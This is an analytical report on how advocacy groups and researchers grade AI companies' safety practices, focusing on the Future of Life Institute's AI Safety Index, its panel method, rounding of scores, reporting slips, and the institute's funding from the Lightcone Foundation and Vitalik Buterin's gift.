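# Advocacy groups as graders of AI companies: independence, funding and panel bias

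## Who grades AI companies, and what would make a grader independent?

Several organisations grade AI companies on how responsibly they behave. The best-known grades appear in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a non-profit that also campaigns for limits on AI. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on the American school scale of A to F. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France failed.

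FLI is an advocacy organisation, a non-profit that publicly campaigns for particular policies or outcomes. It is also a grader, a body that publishes scores or letter grades for companies. This invites the suspicion that it will mark down an industry it campaigns against. The Index's seven expert reviewers read evidence on 37 indicators, which are single items such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. They give each company one grade in each of six domains, which are groups of indicators such as Risk Assessment.

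### Why outside grades exist

Most of what AI companies do about safety is voluntary, including many of the measures in their frontier safety frameworks. These documents set out how a company will test its most capable models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Around a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of developers promised to publish such frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve developers that had kept the promise and six that had not. They also point out that xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results normally go. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research showing that companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on protecting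 model weights, the files that make up a trained model.

In the European Union, a company can now show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges it to give regulators a safety framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the fines are for violating the company's own framework, which the company writes and can rewrite. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their systems approached certain levels of danger.

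Companies also decide what outsiders get to know. In 2025, a Stanford team that scores how much AI developers disclose asked 23 of them for a report. Seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The thirteen companies that the team scored averaged 41 points out of 100. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritize transparency, since no industry-wide incentive pushes them all the same way.

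Few of the people who could use an assessment of what AI companies publish have time to read the documents themselves, so someone else has to. Stelling and colleagues read more than 100 pages of frameworks and wrote over 100,000 words justifying their scores. They expect regulators to use such work to find gaps in the rules, and investors to use it to gauge their exposure. Businesses that build on another company's model may inherit liability and want to know how much. Campaigners can use the findings too, and journalists report on rankings. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) was a news story based on one set of scores.

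### The graders

FLI grades the widest range of conduct, from risk testing to whistleblowing to military contracts. SaferAI, the French non-profit where Stelling and colleagues did their work, scores only companies' written frameworks, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI also works on policy and technical standards, and its founder, Campos, writes in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that it advises governments and companies.

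AI Lab Watch is a website run by one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who launched it without funding or affiliation. When releasing a new version, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and called the site mostly a collection of information (*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, 2025).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an academic project by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. It scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, so a company that is open about poor practice can still score well. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

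Common Sense Media calls itself the leading American "advocacy group for children and families" (Common Sense Media, 2023). It has rated films, games and apps for parents for two decades and now rates AI products too. In May 2026 it opened a Youth AI Safety Institute to rate them on a larger scale. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the group's ratings, which include "moderate risk" for Anthropic's Claude, "high risk" for ChatGPT-5 and "unacceptable risk" for xAI's Grok.

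Those last ratings are of products, and testing a product or a model is different from grading a company's conduct. A tester, such as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the model questions or tasks and records the output. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models first matched the institute's PhD-level experts on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024. Anyone with the same model and questions can repeat that measurement. A judgement about whether a company's board would really stop a profitable launch isn't repeatable in the same sense, because the grader has to form a view from policies, news reports and survey answers.

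The two activities overlap. FLI's evidence includes test results, and testers depend on the conduct of the company whose model they test. In April 2026, AISI could not properly check the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that this left the public with only OpenAI's word about them.

"Conduct" is also a broad term, so two honest graders can disagree. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives them 5% and 20% respectively. Stelling and colleagues explain that they credit only what a framework commits a company to, and Meta's is more explicit than Google DeepMind's. The other scorecards also count research output and model cards.

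### Three kinds of independence

A grader is financially independent if its income does not depend on the companies it grades, or on anyone else who gains from a particular grade. The Future of Life Institute says it accepts no donations from Big Tech or from companies seeking to build artificial general intelligence, a policy that meets at least the first condition. The Youth AI Safety Institute does not meet that condition. Common Sense Media (2026) names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the institute's funders, and acknowledges on the institute's website that "some of our funders make AI products that we test."

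Organisational independence depends on who picks the criteria and the reviewers, and who can change the result. The Youth AI Safety Institute offers more evidence of this independence than FLI does. Bruce Reed, who leads the institute, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what gets published. The institute also bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its advisory board. FLI, a campaigning organisation, convenes the panel and supplies the evidence, and the outside reviewers then set the grades.

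The Stanford index has outsiders review its indicators, and two team members score every item separately. Companies can then respond before publication, and in 2025 their responses raised scores by almost ten points on average. Wan and colleagues describe companies clarifying and correcting their disclosures, which is the purpose of a right of reply. But the process also lets companies influence their own grades, and a reader would have to check each change to tell how much of the increase came from legitimate corrections and how much from that influence.

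A grader is intellectually independent if it has made no prior public commitment that a particular grade would support or undermine. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not meet this standard, because high grades would have been awkward given its public stance on AI. Its newsletter lists a "Protect What's Human" campaign alongside the Index, and its chair, Max Tegmark, responded to the July grades by saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff".

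SaferAI has a similar but smaller problem. Campos says that SaferAI co-wrote the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI then scored that framework, and G42 came third of twelve, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose the connection in a footnote. The score may well be fair, since a company advised by risk-management specialists should end up with a better framework by their criteria. But favouritism could also have put G42 third, and readers can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

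So a body can have one kind of independence and lack another. FLI turns down company money but has a public position on the companies, while the Youth AI Safety Institute takes company money but keeps the companies away from its results. Reed says that the institute will not do advocacy, but its parent, Common Sense Media, will. In January 2026 the parent and OpenAI jointly backed a California ballot measure on children and AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI is therefore an ally of the parent, while its foundation funds the institute and the institute rates its product. Common Sense Media published critical assessments of ChatGPT before the institute opened, which reflects well on its record but is weaker evidence about ratings under the new funding.

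The academics have ties too. Kevin Klyman, an author of the Stanford index, started a job at Google in October 2025. The paper states that the scores were final by then and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions. The team also measures transparency in order to increase it. That goal is mild compared with FLI's, but a grader with no goals for the industry would be hard to find.

### Ways for a grade to be wrong

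Independence describes a grader's position, and a grade can be right or wrong whether or not the grader is independent. Averaging the reviewers' scores removes only some kinds of error.

Random error has no consistent direction. For example, one reviewer might miss a document while another reads a vague sentence generously. Bias is error that tends in one direction. Suppose five reviewers grade a company that deserves a C, which is worth 2.0 points on the American scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

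| Reviewer | Random error only | Everyone half a grade too low |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Second | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Third | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Fifth | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 |

In the middle column, only one reviewer is exactly right, but the errors cancel and the average is correct. In the right-hand column, the grades have the same spread, 1.4 points from lowest to highest, but the average is half a grade too low. This panel has a shared bias, meaning that all or most of its reviewers err in the same direction, and the spread of the grades doesn't reveal it.

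Adding reviewers to a panel reduces random error but not a bias the reviewers share. If their random errors are independent, the expected squared error of the panel's average is b² + s²/n, where b is the shared bias, s² is the variance of individual grades and n is the number of reviewers. With the spread in the table (s² is about 0.29) and a shared bias of 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.06 for five reviewers and 0.25 + 0.003 for a hundred, so the larger panel's average is still off by about half a grade.

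Severity is one reviewer's tendency to give lower or higher grades than others for the same evidence. If only one of five reviewers is harsh and marks half a grade lower, the average falls by 0.1 of a grade. Anyone who can see each reviewer's grades for several companies can spot the pattern and correct for it. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't do this for the Index.

In the halo effect, a reviewer's general impression of a company affects their scores on separate matters, so someone who admires a firm's research also rates its whistleblowing policy more highly. Anthropic leads five of the Index's six domains, which could be due to a halo effect or to Anthropic being the most careful company in most respects.

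An error of half a grade can decide whether a company fails. In July 2026 the three failing companies had overall scores of 0.65, 0.47 and 0.33, and a D- starts at about 0.7. If the whole panel had been half a grade too harsh on every company, correcting the scores would leave no F in the table. The ranking would stay the same, because a shared bias can change it only by affecting some companies more than others.

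There is no answer key for grading a company's conduct, although all of this assumes that a right grade exists. One reader of AI Lab Watch's scorecard asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean, which is a reasonable question for any of these graders. A more practical test is whether competent people with no stake in the outcome would give about the same grade if they applied the same stated standard to the same evidence.

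### Why the graders tend to be advocates

Grading AI companies is slow work. The Stanford index took its team a year, and FLI's reviewers are volunteers. Most of the people willing and able to do it already worry about AI. Stuart Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook and has warned publicly about AI's dangers for years. David Krueger was a founding research director at AISI and now also runs a non-profit, Evitable. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* rightly reported that FLI has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share significant concerns about advanced AI.

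FLI calls the Index "impartial" and says it is meant to create "reputational pressure". These aims can conflict, since a campaigner gets more headlines from an F than from a B. But impartiality can also make the pressure more effective. Pressure works only if a company that improves sees its grade improve, and companies have little reason to answer a grader they think has already decided. Five of the nine companies answered FLI's survey for the July edition, and Tegmark told Axios that at first there had been almost no interest.

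To establish bias, a critic has to show that graders' views led them to give a different grade from the one the evidence supports. Holding a view is not itself evidence of a wrong grade, because the view may be correct, and then grades that agree with it are correct too. A panel of people who think the dangers are exaggerated would not be neutral either, especially in a domain called Existential Safety.

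Mistral, which had just come last, told Axios that the Index penalises open models like its own, which customers can adapt and fit with their own safety controls. The company has a motive to complain, but it says which companies the Index penalises and why, so readers can check the claim by counting how many of the 37 indicators give credit only for controls that the developer itself operates.

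## How does the AI Safety Index turn evidence into a grade?

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) selects the indicators and companies, collects the evidence and then gives it to a panel to grade. FLI also sets the formula that combines the panel's grades into one score, so it still influences the result after the panel starts work.

### Indicators and companies

FLI divides the indicators of the Summer 2026 edition as follows.

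| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, rewards for reporting flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, privacy, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company's written framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling far more capable AI, internal monitoring, safety research |
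| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and record |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, policy engagement |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use. In the Summer 2025 edition, FLI explained that it favours indicators that reveal real differences between companies, cover practice more than promises, and have enough public evidence behind them. The need for public evidence excludes some important matters, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft, which companies rarely disclose.

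Sorting indicators into domains also affects their weights, since each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. A reviewer who weighted all the indicators in a domain equally would give each of the four governance indicators 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators 1/60. In Summer 2025, lobbying on AI regulation was one of five governance indicators, so its share under equal weighting was 1/30. By Winter 2025 FLI had moved it to Information Sharing, which halved that share and, if anything, helps companies that lobby against regulation.

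FLI chose the nine companies by their models' places on the Arena leaderboard on 11 April 2026, their continued investment in advanced systems, and their region. It wants at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, and Mistral is the only European one. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. These choices determine which companies can get bad publicity from a low grade. Including one company shouldn't affect another's grade, because FLI asks reviewers to grade against absolute standards and not on a curve.

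### Evidence

FLI's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from what the companies publish: model documentation, research papers, policies, blog posts and interviews with their leaders. They added benchmark results, news reports and assessments by other organisations. On 20 April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Two questions asked about a company's financial and other ties to the outsiders who test its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

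FLI gets some of its evidence from other non-profits. SaferAI supplied the indicators for Safety Frameworks and the underlying evidence, and the list of companies' safety research builds on AI Lab Watch. The AI Whistleblower Initiative helped FLI analyse whistleblowing policies. FLI's own reviewers do all the scoring, but if SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could carry over into the Index. SaferAI's scorecard and the Index would then share an error while seeming to confirm each other.

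The staff arrange all this into grading sheets, which take up about 85 pages of the report. The sheet for each indicator has a definition, an explanation of why the indicator matters, the relevant laws and a column of facts for each company. The sheet on dangerous-capability tests lists five kinds of biological and chemical test for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, including probing by nine biologists and two chemists. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral are just "Not Mentioned".

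FLI has considerable discretion, since it decides which news stories count as credible and how much detail each company's column gets. The passages on why an indicator matters also give reviewers FLI's case for it along with the evidence. Experts in the field can disregard that case, but FLI could have sent the facts without it. FLI does publish the sheets, so a company that thinks its column is wrong or too brief can point to the specific line.

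### The panel's rules

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) selected the seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. For the first edition, FLI favoured academics over people from industry to reduce such conflicts, which suggests that by conflicts it mainly means ties to companies. The reviewers got the sheets on 3 June and could add comments to their grades.

Four rules affect how much room there is for bias.

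**Reviewers set their own weights within a domain**, so two reviewers who agree on every fact about a company can still grade it differently. In Summer 2025, one reviewer gave more weight to how a company treats and governs risk than to how well it understands risk, because understanding is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. FLI reports that in 2026 reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral also sought defence partnerships. Reviewers also treated missing evidence on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral differently. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies.

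**Not every reviewer grades every domain.** FLI matches reviewers to domains by expertise but doesn't state how many graded each one. A single grade counts for a seventh of a domain's average if all seven reviewers graded it, and for a third if only three did. Using different reviewers also makes domains harder to compare. Harsher reviewers could account for part of the gap between the other domains and Existential Safety, which FLI calls the weakest across the industry. Comparisons between companies within a domain are more reliable because the same people grade all nine companies.

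A domain score is the unweighted average of its reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Nothing limits the effect of an outlier. If four reviewers give a company a C (2.0) and a fifth gives it an F (0), the average is 1.6, which is a D+.

FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and publishes the averages with a selection of unattributed comments. Readers can't tell a C that every reviewer gave from a C that averages two As and two Fs. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for an academic to fail a company that might hire their students. But it also means that only FLI can check how much the reviewers agreed, and FLI publishes no measure of agreement.

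### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
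| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

FLI publishes the value of each letter (A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3 and so on) but not how it turns an average back into a letter. It appears to round down, giving each company the highest letter whose value its score has reached. Anthropic gets a C+ (2.3) for a score of 2.66, even though that is much closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's 2.28 is just below 2.3 and gets a C, and xAI's 0.65 is just below 0.7 and gets an F. All 30 overall scores in the four editions fit this rule.

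| Letter | F | D- | D | D+ | C- | C | C+ | B- | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

The index rounds down every company's score, which treats them alike but makes the headline grades harsher. Rounding to the nearest letter grade would have given Anthropic a B- and xAI a D-.

Because each letter covers a range of scores, nobody can recompute an overall score from the domain letters alone. OpenAI's letters show why.

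| Domain | OpenAI's letter | Lowest possible score | Must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Current Harms | C | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Safety Frameworks | C+ | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Governance & Accountability | C | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Information Sharing | B- | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Average | | 2.10 | 2.45 |

The letter grades are consistent with any score from 2.10 up to 2.45. The published 2.28 is near the middle of that range, but some scores within it would have earned a C+.

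In Summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the domain scores as numbers, so readers could check the overall score against them. Anthropic's were 2.5, 2.8, 2.15, 1.0, 3.7 and 3.7, which average to 2.64, the overall score FLI published. The Summer 2026 report gives only letter grades for the domains, so readers can't check some of its findings. For example, FLI writes that OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+ there.

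### How OpenAI lost its C+

OpenAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, as its score went from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3. It missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, raising about three of the 42 grades by one step, such as from C to C+, would have closed the gap. Some reviewers skipped some domains, so fewer might have been enough.

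A change that small is not evidence that OpenAI's conduct got worse. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, and FLI had added two indicators. OpenAI's letter grades rose in two domains and fell in three. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but stayed above the cut-off, so the company kept its C. FLI's scorecard has a downward arrow next to OpenAI's earlier grade but none next to Google DeepMind's.

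### Four editions

The table combines figures from all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, including the first, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
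| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The three leaders all score higher than they did in 2024, but this doesn't necessarily mean they have become more responsible. Most of the rise came between the first two editions, when FLI cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and renamed the Transparency & Communication domain Information Sharing. In that domain, Anthropic went from a D+ to an A-, OpenAI from a D- to a B and Google DeepMind from a D to a B, while the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, fell from a C to a D. Companies rarely change that much in seven months, so much of the difference is more likely due to a change in what the domain measured.

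The panel has changed less than the indicators. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell have graded all four editions and made up more than half of the latest panel. Yoshua Bengio left after the first edition for lack of time, and Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for the third. Robert Trager joined for the fourth, while Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman did not return.

A company's overall score can stay stable while its domain grades change, even when the indicators are nearly the same. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but four of its six domain letter grades rose and the other two fell.

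OpenAI's grade in Current Harms has swung more than most, from a D+ to a B, then to a C- and a C. FLI's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), attributes the lower Current Harms scores of December 2025 largely to incidents involving ChatGPT. But the domain's seven indicators at that time covered benchmark results, watermarking, privacy and protection against tampering, not incidents. FLI added an indicator on incidents only in the next edition. So reviewers seem to have considered events that the indicators left out. That was reasonable for a domain called Current Harms, but it means the list of indicators is an incomplete guide to what the panel grades.

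### Errors in the 2026 report

The Future of Life Institute made several small errors in the July 2026 report. For example, the text introducing the results gives OpenAI a C+ with a score of 2.28, while the table next to it gives a C. The C is correct under the cut-offs applied to every other score, and the institute also uses it on the Index's web page.

FLI also writes that no company scores above a C- in Existential Safety. The best grade in the table is a D+, so the sentence is literally true, but any reader would take it to mean that a company got a C-. The same sentence appears in the two-page summary and on the web page. Elsewhere, FLI announces "eight companies" and then lists nine. Its description of Governance & Accountability is about how openly companies share information, which belongs to a different domain.

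FLI writes that no company ran human uplift trials on the models it graded. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. However, the grading sheet for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro lists preliminary results from an outside laboratory's uplift trial. These statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be right, since part of the sheet's entry comes from documentation for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro.

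Earlier editions had similar slips. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the Summer 2025 edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives the number of indicators as 34, but the full report has 33. The full report also gives DeepSeek both a D and a D- for Current Harms.

None of these errors changes a published score, and they don't favour or harm companies in any consistent way. They look like poor proofreading, but they matter somewhat because outsiders can't see the individual grades and so can't check whether FLI took more care with the averages than with the text.

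### The limits FLI admits

FLI is fairly open about the weaknesses of its method. FLI relies on what companies disclose, so it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. It can't verify companies' claims and assumes their official reports are truthful. The index may emphasize measures that are easy to document over things that are hard to measure, such as a company's safety culture.

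FLI also concedes that the Current Harms domain relies on benchmarks and documented incidents, so it probably understates the harm AI does. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI accepts that panel reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called its method "rather Western-centric" and warned that this might lower the scores of Chinese companies, which face more regulation and less pressure to publish voluntary policies. The 2026 list of limitations no longer includes that warning. FLI now gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain, and it attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to China's regulation, so the extra context may have earned the two companies some credit.

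Neither list includes the fact that FLI campaigns for limits on the companies it grades. FLI also selects the indicators, the evidence and the panel, so it could reasonably have listed its campaigning as a limitation.

### How companies have responded

Companies can influence the evidence by answering the survey. Three of seven did so for Summer 2025, five of eight for Winter 2025 and five of nine for Summer 2026, when Meta took part and xAI stopped. A company can get a high grade without answering, as Anthropic did when it came first in Summer 2025, and answering doesn't guarantee one, since Z.ai answered and got a D-. Unlike the Stanford index, FLI's published method has no stage at which companies can respond to draft grades.

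Tegmark told Axios that the survey is already affecting companies' internal discussions. That may be true, but Tegmark has an interest in thinking so.

Few companies have disputed their grades in public. After the Winter 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told Euronews (2025) that it takes a "rigorous, science-led approach" and described its safety framework, but did not dispute its C grade. xAI replied to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automated response. The other six companies did not immediately respond to that newspaper.

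Mistral's objection, the most substantial one, concerns open models. The company told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. AFP's French story, Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, reports Mistral's argument that FLI designed the framework for closed models, which customers can't download or modify. Mistral also says it complies with the EU's AI Act. Tegmark replied that FLI had contacted Mistral many times and that the company chose not to answer the survey.

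The grades give Mistral's argument some support. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai all release many open models, and none got an overall grade above D-. But none has published a safety framework, so the low grades could reflect that instead. Openness can't fully explain Mistral's F in Current Harms, because Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- there.

An open developer can also publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy. By Summer 2025, Meta had released the weights of its models and published a framework, and the panel gave it 1.5 for Safety Frameworks, the same score as Google DeepMind. The method may well put Mistral at a disadvantage on some indicators, but the company could raise its grade on others without closing its models.

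## Who pays the organisations that grade AI companies?

The reviewers who set the grades in the AI Safety Index are volunteers, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) pays the staff who choose the indicators and collect the evidence. Almost all of FLI's income comes from one donor, the Lightcone Foundation. FLI set up Lightcone, whose first board consisted of four of FLI's five directors.

### The 2025 accounts

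The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which an outside firm audited, list $45,234,659 in contributions. Lightcone gave $45,197,838 of that, and all other contributors together gave $36,821, less than 0.1% of the total.

FLI spent $46.2 million that year. More than half, $26.7 million, went to other charities as grants. FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, more than its $5.0 million payroll, and $4.4 million on legal and professional fees. It doesn't list the Index as a separate item, but a twice-yearly report with unpaid reviewers probably costs little compared with these sums. None of FLI's money carried donor restrictions at the end of the year, so no donor could threaten to withdraw funds set aside for the Index.

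### Where Lightcone's money came from

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave FLI a very large sum in cryptocurrency. FLI had been a small charity until then. The table combines the 2025 accounts with the earlier tax filings in *Future Of Life Institute*, a page in the non-profit database run by the news organisation ProPublica.

| Year | Contributions | Spending, including grants | Net assets at year end |
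|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $2.4 million |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $16.1 million | $537.1 million |
| 2022 | $0.02 million | $379.0 million | $11.6 million |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $16.3 million | $1.2 million |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | $17.4 million | $5.1 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $46.2 million | $4.3 million |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had almost nothing left by the end of 2022. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for that year show $150.8 million in investment losses and $372.7 million in grants. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on a website for fundraisers, lists the biggest grant as $162,587,667 "to establish the Lightcone Foundation". Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which must be wrong, because Lightcone's first tax return, republished on the website Siviq, shows exactly that sum arriving from related organisations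 in 2022.

Kindora also lists $25 million for another new organisation, the Future of Life Foundation. FLI gave away too little in 2021, 2023 and 2024 to have made that grant in any of those years, so it probably dates from 2022 as well. The two grants make up about half of what FLI gave away in 2022, and Kindora's list doesn't show where the rest went.

FLI had only $2.4 million before 2021, so nearly all of Lightcone's starting capital must have come from that year's donations. FLI calls Buterin its largest donor by far. The money Lightcone now sends FLI is therefore very likely what remains of Buterin's gift, plus investment returns. The records don't prove this for every dollar, because Lightcone could have received other gifts after 2022.

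Lightcone's money will eventually run out. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* puts its assets at $174.4 million. That figure is probably for the end of 2024, because the same profile lists a $21,050,000 grant to FLI, the exact amount FLI reported receiving from related organisations that year. Without investment gains, $174.4 million would cover the 2025 payment to FLI and nearly three more of that size, or fewer if Lightcone keeps funding other groups too. When the money runs out, FLI will have to spend less or find new donors, and its independence will depend on who those donors are.

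### FLI's defence

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its website, in *Finances*, that it takes no money from governments or from AI companies, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. It says that Buterin's gift, part of which serves as an endowment, helps guarantee its independence. Its board has also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

The accounts support the claim about independence from donors. FLI raised so little from outsiders in 2025 that losing all of them would hardly have mattered. A campaign group that relies on public donations can raise more by alarming people, which gives it an incentive to publish bad grades. FLI doesn't need bad grades to pay its staff, though it may want them for other reasons.

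FLI's web page is misleading about where its money comes from. It mentions more than 1,800 donations since 2014 and says that FLI "continually seeks to diversify its funding base", but it doesn't name Lightcone or disclose that 99% of FLI's income came from one source. FLI describes the money as "funds functioning as an endowment", while its auditors record a contribution from a related party. Both descriptions are defensible, since largely the same people have controlled FLI and Lightcone.

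In 2022 Lightcone's directors were Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. All four were also on the board of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2024, and FLI confirms that Aguirre, its executive director, was still on Lightcone's board when the 2025 accounts were prepared. With this arrangement, outsiders can't change a grade by threatening to stop giving, nor can they put financial pressure on FLI to fix the Index if they think it is unfair.

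FLI counted two of its five directors as independent in its tax return for 2024, which Siviq also republished. The tax form's definition mostly concerns pay from the charity and business dealings with it, so a director who owns shares in a graded company can still count as independent. FLI reported that every director had filed a disclosure statement and that the board had identified no conflicts of interest that year.

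Lightcone's investments could also create a conflict. At the end of 2022 it held $129.5 million in publicly traded securities and $11.6 million in closely held companies, according to Siviq's copy of its return. The investments aren't named in that copy. If they include an ordinary stock market fund, FLI's endowment would grow when Alphabet and Meta did well, which would give FLI an incentive to grade them leniently. The incentive is weak, since a C instead of a D is unlikely to move Alphabet's share price. Lightcone could remove the doubt by publishing its holdings.

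### Buterin's break with FLI

In March 2026 Buterin said that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had moved into political advocacy that he did not agree with. He was FLI's largest donor but could only object in public, which suggests that large gifts do not buy influence over the organisation. FLI says that his gift was unconditional and that he has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

The dispute had no visible effect on FLI's finances. In the accounts it issued in June 2026, FLI reported no material events since the end of 2025, and it published the fourth Index in July. FLI already had the money, so Buterin could withhold only future gifts.

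This is good evidence that Buterin doesn't control FLI. It is weaker evidence about donors in general, because a donor who pays year by year has more power than one who gave everything at once. It also suggests that FLI's own leaders set its political direction, and that their views are a more likely source of any bias in the Index than Buterin's money.

### Elon Musk

Musk paid for FLI's first grant programme in AI safety research and now owns xAI, one of the companies FLI grades. He also co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. Reuters reported in March 2023, citing the European Union's transparency register, that Musk's foundation was FLI's main funder.

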